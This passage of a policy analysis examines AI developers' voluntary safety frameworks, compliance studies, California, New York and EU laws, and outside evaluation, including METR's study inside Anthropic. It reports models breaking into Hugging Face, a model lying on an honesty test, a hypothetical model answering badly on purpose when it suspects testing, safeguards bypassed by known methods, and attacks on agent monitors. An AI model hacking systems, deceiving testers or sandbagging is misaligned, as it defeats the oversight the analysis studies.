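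A policy can also help a company's safety staff get things done. Filters on weapons questions needed work from many Anthropic teams with other priorities, and Karnofsky believes the company would not have made the filters as robust without something like its scaling policy. He no longer expects companies to compete much over the wording of their policies. He now thinks committed employees at some companies do good work, and other companies match the parts outsiders can see.

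Competitors did follow Anthropic's first move, OpenAI publishing a framework three months after it and Google DeepMind eight months after it. Some companies have since adopted similar filters on biology. But the British government was asking for such policies at the same time, so Anthropic can't take all the credit. The quality of the copied safeguards is also disputed. Habryka estimated, after only a few hours' thought by his own account, that someone could get round any model's protections with about ten hours of effort, a small obstacle for anyone seriously trying to build a biological weapon.

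Other companies adopted Anthropic's commitment to hold back models less fully than the rest of its policy. Google DeepMind's first framework let the company apply additional protocols instead of putting a model on hold, and OpenAI added its clause about competitors six months after Anthropic had broadened its own. Companies can apparently copy each other's exceptions as well as their safeguards, although the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI copied Anthropic.

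Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments. OpenAI did not do so immediately, and that August it slowed its Astra model under its existing rules for Critical capabilities. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. The Astra slowdown is at least a partial counterexample, and a reason to think Anthropic gave up on binding rules too soon. But OpenAI was also responding to its models' break-in at Hugging Face, so its restraint is not good evidence of a race to the top.

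Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, supported Amodei's call that September for the industry to slow down. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed the call while policymakers were divided. Amodei's legislative proposals at the end of November had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

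In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Amodei notes that a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. It is too early to know whether competitors will follow Anthropic's pause in November.

Karpf objects that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down, and doubts that the industry should police itself. A general slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage. But Karnofsky argues that the leader is the most credible company to propose a slowdown, because nobody can dismiss the proposal as a complaint from a company that is behind. Competitors could test Anthropic's sincerity by asking for terms that would reduce its lead.

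So far, the race to the top has worked best for practices that are visible and fairly cheap. There is little evidence that any company has withheld a valuable model because a competitor withheld one.

### Pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more direct remedy in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). If a developer's model failed a set of dangerous-capability tests, the developer would pause some of its research and notify other developers, which would pause related work. They would resume once they had analysed the danger and added adequate protections. The pause could depend on public pressure, an agreement between the companies, a shared auditor or a law.

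A joint pause would weaken both incentives in the Heron example. Suppose $400 million of the $500 million cost of withholding is business that would go to competitors. If they pause too, withholding costs Heron's developer only $100 million. The expected penalty needed to make it keep its promise falls from $450 million to $50 million, and so does its gain from not finding the danger. But a company that is behind could exaggerate a test result to stop the leader, so someone other than the companies would have to confirm the result.

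Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to agreements between developers to delay products. American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay products looks much like an agreement to limit supply. Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

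A narrow agreement would be easier to defend under antitrust law than a general slowdown. An independent auditor could apply published safety criteria, and the companies could avoid exchanging prices or launch plans. They could also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge the arrangement. Each company can still pause on its own, but it can't be sure the others will join.

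A legal requirement to pause would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. It would also bind a company that prefers to race, which no voluntary agreement can do.

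## How well promises are kept and what the law enforces

As long as no law makes developers pause, a lot depends on whether they keep their voluntary promises. Researchers have tried to measure this several times. Developers' results are mediocre overall, but the studies mostly measure what companies disclose, because outsiders can rarely see more.

### The scores

The most careful study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers the commitments that companies made in 2023 and 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two of them answered every question separately, agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent,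 followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it signed a year after the first companies.

Some of the answers bear directly on self-testing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models for all the risks that the commitments name, and only they had arranged to share non-public information with the government. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. The worst results were for protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but the figure can't exceed 21 percent if eleven companies scored zero and none of the others got full marks.)

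A company scored zero on a question whenever the researchers found no public evidence, though only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything. Companies also have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private, so the 17 percent score may well be too low. Other scores are too high. The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies passed automatically because they made no models that produce either.

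The wording of the commitments was also a problem. Companies had promised to reward people who report flaws in their systems. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that several of the resulting programs did not cover ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, thought even such a program "arguably complies with the commitment".

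The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest of the Seoul commitments to check. Eight of the twenty companies that eventually signed had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve existing frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawing on practice in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. Their more serious finding was that the commitments are often too vague for a reader to tell whether a company has kept them. Nobody can therefore calculate a compliance rate for much of what companies promised in Seoul.

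The Midas Project, a watchdog group, grades the signatories. It gives Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The broadest assessment is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, the grades cover six categories, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing, and use both public information and material from the companies. Only five of the eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition (Fortune, 2025), so a low grade may partly reflect not responding. eWEEK's *No Major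 AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also notes that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

The index is more useful for tracking promises over time. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A study that only checks whether companies follow their current policies would miss these changes.

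### Documented lapses

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat competitors by "meaningful margins". It published a model card, its name for a system card, 22 days later. The card had eight pages and only a brief section on safety. Google published the detailed results on 28 April, almost five weeks after release, and concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including by outside testers. But it admitted that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute only after release.

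Google had also said that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish a model card with the full launch. This is a weak excuse, because the company had already offered the model to all its free users. But the Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing test results, so Google could still say it had kept its word. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool that year, and xAI still hadn't published one weeks after releasing Grok 4.

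In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic disclosed four lapses of its own. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy that specified them. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. One area had lacked a safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk. The missing techniques matter most, because leaving them out could have made a model look less capable than it was, and nobody outside the company was likely to have noticed.

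The best-documented cases since then come from the Midas Project. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three cases in which a company released a model and then disputed what its own framework required.

xAI provides the clearest example. In August 2025, the company published a framework under which it could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. The company replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. A numerical limit does little to constrain a company that can decide which models the limit covers after seeing their scores.

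In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as High in cybersecurity. By Gallagher's reading, the company's framework required safeguards against misalignment for any such model. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet that standard, but it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. Two outside readers, Adler and Mowshowitz, found the wording unambiguous. Even under OpenAI's interpretation, the company was relying on the model being unable to work autonomously for long periods, which it said it had no robust way to test.

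Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3 the same month. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when performance rises materially. It first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied because Deep Think ran on that model, and later added that it had done further tests and found the update safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher plausibly infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the public had used that model for a week before Google published any evaluation of it.

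Nearly all of these cases began with something anyone could see, such as a missing document or a published score above a published limit. Outsiders seldom discover that a test was weak. They know about Anthropic's missing elicitation techniques because Anthropic disclosed the omission. They know about a rushed test at OpenAI because an insider told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The list of known lapses is therefore incomplete. It is also a poor basis for ranking companies, because a developer that publishes precise limits and detailed results gives critics much more to check than one that publishes neither.

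### Three laws

Legislators have started to turn these promises into legal duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties directly, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how a company can meet them.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and Code |
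|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Providers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or that the EU's AI Office designates |
| What they publish | A framework, and a report on each new model | Same, with safety measures "in detail" | A framework, in shortened form if necessary |
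| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | Optional | Optional | Code requires it, with two exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | For some safety staff | None | Under a general EU directive |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
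| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines from August 2026 under the Act's original timetable |

**California.** The framework must cover how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. For each new model, the company must summarise its risk assessments and describe any part outsiders played in them. It can do this in a system card, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes. SB 53 also prohibits false statements about catastrophic risks or about the company's compliance with its framework, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

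SB 53 partly covers internal deployment by requiring companies to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Companies must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The office also receives incident reports, which are exempt from public-records law, and publishes an anonymised summary once a year. The attorney general can sue for violations, but SB 53 doesn't give any state body the power to refuse a release.

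Outsiders can't easily tell which companies SB 53 covers, because they usually have to estimate how much computing power went into a model. In May 2026, CSIS found only three models above the law's computing threshold in public estimates, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Anthropic has nevertheless published a framework to comply with the law, so it evidently thinks the law covers it or soon will.

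Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, so companies now only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. New York's bill lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois has since made outside evaluation compulsory.

SB 53's whistleblower protections are also narrow. They cover employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025), and large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer in another role who sees a manipulated test may not qualify.

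SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, so it would probably not protect an employee who took the same concerns to an outside evaluator. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in autumn 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact for METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, during reviews of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures.

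The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, legislators gave up the prohibition and accepted fines a tenth as large. In return, they kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will oversee compliance at the developers' expense. They also dropped protection for whistleblowers, which CSIS considers a missed opportunity because such protection costs little. Without the prohibition, developers still decide whether to release a model, as in California.

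The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. It covers more models and more kinds of harm than the American laws do, but gives little detail. The Code of Practice supplies that detail for companies that sign it, and others must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

The Act lets a company do its own evaluations, but the Code requires signatories to use an independent outside evaluator as well, unless the new model is comparable to one already considered safe enough or the company can't find suitable experts. Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, since a small upgrade hardly needs a complete outside review and few organisations can test frontier models well. But the first depends on knowing that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one, which is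 much of what the evaluation is supposed to establish. The second could excuse many companies for as long as evaluators remain scarce. Yoshua Bengio, who led the Code's work on technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", while companies complained that even this rule went beyond the Act.

The European Commission has stronger powers than the American states. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict it or take it off the market. A general EU directive, which CSIS describes as quite strict, protects whistleblowers, although the Code itself gives only basic examples of good practice.

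The American laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome ones.

### What the fines can do

In the earlier Heron example, the developer would keep its promise to withhold a dangerous model only if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeded $450 million. O'Melveny, another law firm, confirms that California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In Europe, Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table shows the expected fine if the authorities have a 10 or 50 percent chance of imposing the maximum.

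| | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 10% | Expected fine at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.5 million |
| New York, one later violation | $3 million | $0.3 million | $1.5 million |
| EU, company with $5 billion turnover | $150 million | $15 million | $75 million |
| EU, company with $40 billion turnover | $1.2 billion | $120 million | $600 million |

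Only the last figure exceeds $450 million. California would have to be certain of proving 450 separate violations to reach that amount. For a company with $40 billion in turnover, the expected European fine exceeds $450 million if the chance of having to pay it is above 37.5 percent. For a company with $5 billion in turnover, the fine is below $450 million even if the company is certain to pay.

This somewhat overstates the effect of the European law. Regulators do not always impose the maximum fine, and a company with $40 billion in sales could easily lose more than Heron's $500 million by withholding its best model. If the company faced a 50 percent chance of the maximum fine and expected to lose $50 million from a disaster, as Heron's developer would, it would withhold a model only if doing so cost less than $650 million.

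SB 53 prohibits a developer from breaking its published framework, but not from releasing a dangerous model. Heron's developer would therefore risk the fine only if its framework had promised to withhold such a model. A developer that tests badly and never finds the danger may not have broken its framework, unless the framework specified a better test. The European duty to evaluate models addresses this problem better, provided that the AI Office can recognise a poor evaluation.

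The American laws probably work more by raising the chance of detection than by imposing fines. They require reports and protect whistleblowers, which makes it harder to break a promise quietly. In the Heron example, raising the chance of detection from 10 to 50 percent cuts the penalty needed by four fifths, to $900 million. An official finding that a company lied about safety would also presumably drive away more customers and recruits than a watchdog's blog post would. Even so, embarrassment probably would not do $900 million of harm, given how little Anthropic seems to have suffered from dropping its pledge to pause.

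### The reward for vague text

Suppose Heron's developer is drafting its framework for California. In one draft, the company promises not to release a model if novices using it complete more than 63 percent of the laboratory tasks. In another, it promises to consider the results of such studies and apply appropriate safeguards. If novices using Heron complete 65 percent of the tasks and the company releases it, the company has broken the first promise but probably not the second, so a competent lawyer would recommend the second draft.

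SB 53 does little to stop developers from weakening their own safety commitments. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore lawfully raise a threshold just before its model reached it.

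Anthropic's behaviour is the best evidence that the incentive is real. The company endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of relying on its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic's detailed promises therefore stayed in a voluntary policy, while the framework, which California can enforce, contained little that the company could break. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it.

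Anthropic had an understandable reason to keep its detailed policy separate from the commitments the law enforces, though that reason is a better defence of the company than of the law. Few companies would set ambitious goals if the state could sue them for every one they missed, and the detailed policy might have become vaguer if the law had applied to it.

New York's requirement to describe measures "in detail" should help a little, since California's SB 53 requires companies to describe only their "approach". The European Code goes further by requiring measurable risk tiers. SB 53's ban on false statements still applies to companies with vague frameworks, however weak those frameworks are. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

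Others think flexible text is an advantage. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, argued that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for the same reason. They are probably right that a legislature should not set a pass mark for virology tests by statute. But a state could let each company choose its own mark and still require the company to state it, explain it, and keep reporting results against the old mark for some time after any change. SB 53 would then produce much better evidence without requiring California to choose the mark.

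### Enforcement so far

The first big test of SB 53 came when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that mainly harmed another company's systems therefore did not count, although regulators would want to hear about such a warning sign early.

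Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

State officials used their other powers. Fifteen states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama, one of the fifteen, followed with a subpoena in August, announced in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As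 Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

Bonta may have a stronger tool than SB 53. He approved OpenAI's 2025 restructuring in return for a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The agreement covers only OpenAI, but the company can't rewrite it alone.

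The federal government is investigating too. Duball notes news reports from the end of September that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

These are all investigations, and none of the announcements involves a fine. The federal inquiry could still matter more than the state laws, because the commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If it treats a broken safety promise as deception, the promises in voluntary policies would become partly enforceable, including those that Anthropic left out of its compliance framework. Companies would then have a reason to keep those promises, but also to make fewer of them.

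## Outside evaluators admitted by agreement

Several developers let outsiders test their models or read confidential evidence, although few laws require it. These evaluators have no launch date to meet, so they avoid the main conflict of interest in self-testing. But they can check only what the developer shows them, for as long as the developer allows, and they can't stop a release.

### Levels of access

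| Access | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The public product | What any customer can get the model to do, and how easily its filters fail |
| Early access through an interface | The same findings before release, while the developer can still act on them |
| A version without refusals | What the model is able to do, apart from what it is willing to do |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model recognised a test, held back or cheated |
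| Internal documents and staff | How the company trained, uses and guards the model, and what its public account leaves out |
| Employee-like access | Models still in training, decisions as people make them, and facts nobody thought to put in a document |

Suppose an evaluator asks Heron 100 questions about dangerous viruses. The public product refuses 98 of them, so its filters seem to work. With early access, the evaluator learns this two weeks before launch, when the developer can still fix any weakness. A version without refusals answers 70 questions correctly, so the filters are the main thing keeping users from those answers. On 15 of the other 30, Heron's reasoning includes a plan to answer badly because it is probably being tested, so its real score may be about 85. Internal documents show that the company's own testers reached 90 with better tools. With employee-like access, the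 evaluator also discovers that staff have been using a stronger, untested successor to Heron for a month.

Outside evaluators often have a lot of access in one respect and little in another. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal risk report. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5, it had access to the model itself but couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

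In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. That October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee worked with one from Redwood Research. Testers who had only the models could not have found these weaknesses, because the monitoring systems are not part of the products.

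Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access, since secrets can leak through any outsider they admit. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but attackers would have more reason to target an evaluator that held unreleased models or training secrets.

### Government institutes

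The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models under voluntary agreements. The task force that became the British institute started in 2023 with £100 million, while the American institute received $10 million in 2024. In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release, and it has since signed others.

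US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. Each institute ran its own tests, and together these covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Publicly known methods got past the safeguards in most of the American institute's attempts. Anthropic did not think the model was capable enough to need strong safeguards, so this result was no reason to stop the release. The institutes published their report on 19 November, four weeks after the release, so the public couldn't use it to judge the decision beforehand.

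Government testers have had more influence on safeguards than on release decisions. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It also strengthened its protections against biological misuse after the British institute sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. The company had good reason to want these findings, since the repairs were quick and did not threaten a launch.

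Neither institute is known to have kept a model off the market through a voluntary test. When the US government forced Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026, it was concerned about a technique that someone had already published.

The developer also decides whether and when testing happens. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro to the British institute only after release. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the breaches during testing. It had a good safety reason, but the pause showed that a company can shut out a government tester whenever it chooses.

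Unlike private evaluators, governments can use classified knowledge of weapons and attacks, and they don't need the developer's money. But they have interests of their own. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in 2025 that CAISI would both evaluate American AI and "enhance" it, which gives the testers a reason to welcome good results. In October 2026, the administration also planned to move three of CAISI's officials to the White House.

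### METR inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the eleven-week investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, headcount and AI use.

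Anthropic separately announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that a team of six received company equipment and workspace. The acceleration study was two months old by then, and its investigators had less access than the announcement might suggest. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

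METR saw test scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, which matter because public launches don't show progress that the company keeps to itself. METR also learned when each model had become available to most employees, so it could place released and unreleased models on the same timeline. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

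The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose before and since October 2025. The result depends heavily on the method of analysis.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
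| Main analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A year of progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate equals almost 23 months at the earlier rate, and a year at 1.4 times equals about 17 months. The 95 percent interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, not the choice of which models to include or how to model task difficulty. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

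METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when other developers' models were included. The usual analysis may have understated how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling much more than the second would.

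The benchmarks also consist of tasks with clear answers, so METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Most of the team agreed with that conclusion.

METR found it harder to work out how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher described trying far more ideas because AI could set up experiments that used to take a day or two, while another thought the main factor was probably hiring.

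The 80 percent figure matters for Anthropic's research threshold, which compares progress with what the company would expect without significant help from AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace would have risen to 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI has then multiplied the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, which is short of a doubling. If the pace has tripled, AI has multiplied it by 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1, which is more than a doubling. METR's range therefore includes values on both sides of a doubling, which makes it easier to understand why Anthropic relied on forecasts when it said days later that it had met the threshold.

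Staff estimates were much higher. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Experiments also take time to run, however quickly people set them up.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year and found no obvious ones, according to Lorica. That is worrying, although a small team working for eleven weeks could easily have missed one.

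### Reading a redacted report

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR had negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted the report and whether the report's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is much better than a redacted report that looks complete. But METR also said that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information.

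The public can reasonably conclude that a group of skilled outsiders saw a lot of confidential evidence and thought Anthropic was probably progressing much faster than before. It can also be fairly confident that the company did not dictate this conclusion. In its companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's research threshold, and a company preparing to sell shares would be unlikely to choose to publish that.

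Readers cannot check whether the hidden evidence supports a factor of 2 better than 1.3 or 3, or whether another evaluator would have interpreted it the same way. The assessment also does not establish that Anthropic's unreleased models are safe, because METR was studying the speed of research and did not test those models.

News reports can omit even the limits that METR stated. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It left out the restriction to well-specified tasks, where the evidence was strongest.

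Anthropic's reason for the redactions is reasonable. The evidence that best explains why a company is speeding up will often be the evidence that best helps another company do the same, and a report on the dangers of fast progress should not make progress faster. Sam McCandlish, now Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

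The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, however, and outsiders can't tell how many were needed for safety alone. They have to trust Anthropic to judge this well and METR to object if it doesn't.

More access can make this problem worse. Anthropic made no redactions to the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who had seen only its risk report. For its pilot assessment of four developers in early 2026, METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The acceleration study examined one company's research methods in much more depth, and much more of the study's evidence was redacted. Evaluators may have to accept less access in order to publish more of their evidence.

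Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued shortly beforehand, in a personal capacity, that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives three reasons. Companies mostly learn about competitors' safety methods from public documents, so those documents need enough detail for companies to copy and test the methods. Independent scientists can contribute only if they can see the data. And without the evidence, nobody can tell a tough evaluator from one that is too friendly. She thinks outsiders will have to trust that METR isn't lying, but shouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

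Cotra also doubts that evaluators are ready to act as auditors. Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are usually too vague for anyone to verify, and scientists have no settled way to measure that risk. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and produce new evidence. METR did this in the acceleration study, rather than simply checking a claim Anthropic had made. The study was a success by that standard, but readers still have to trust much of METR's judgement.

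Confidential sharing could reduce that reliance without helping competitors. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report, but the company declined because of the commercially sensitive material. In his letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted that Anthropic might need to keep the material from the public but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

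Anthropic's stated reason is about what would happen if competitors got the information, so it does not fully answer this request. Committees can leak, and Anthropic may not want to send such a document to every legislature that asks, but it could let a few members or their technical advisers read the report on its premises. It could also show the evidence to another expert evaluator, who could then say publicly whether METR's interpretation was sound.

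### Independence

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need an evaluation fee to keep operating. Its source of funding matters because experiments with auditors in other industries suggest that who pays them affects what they report.

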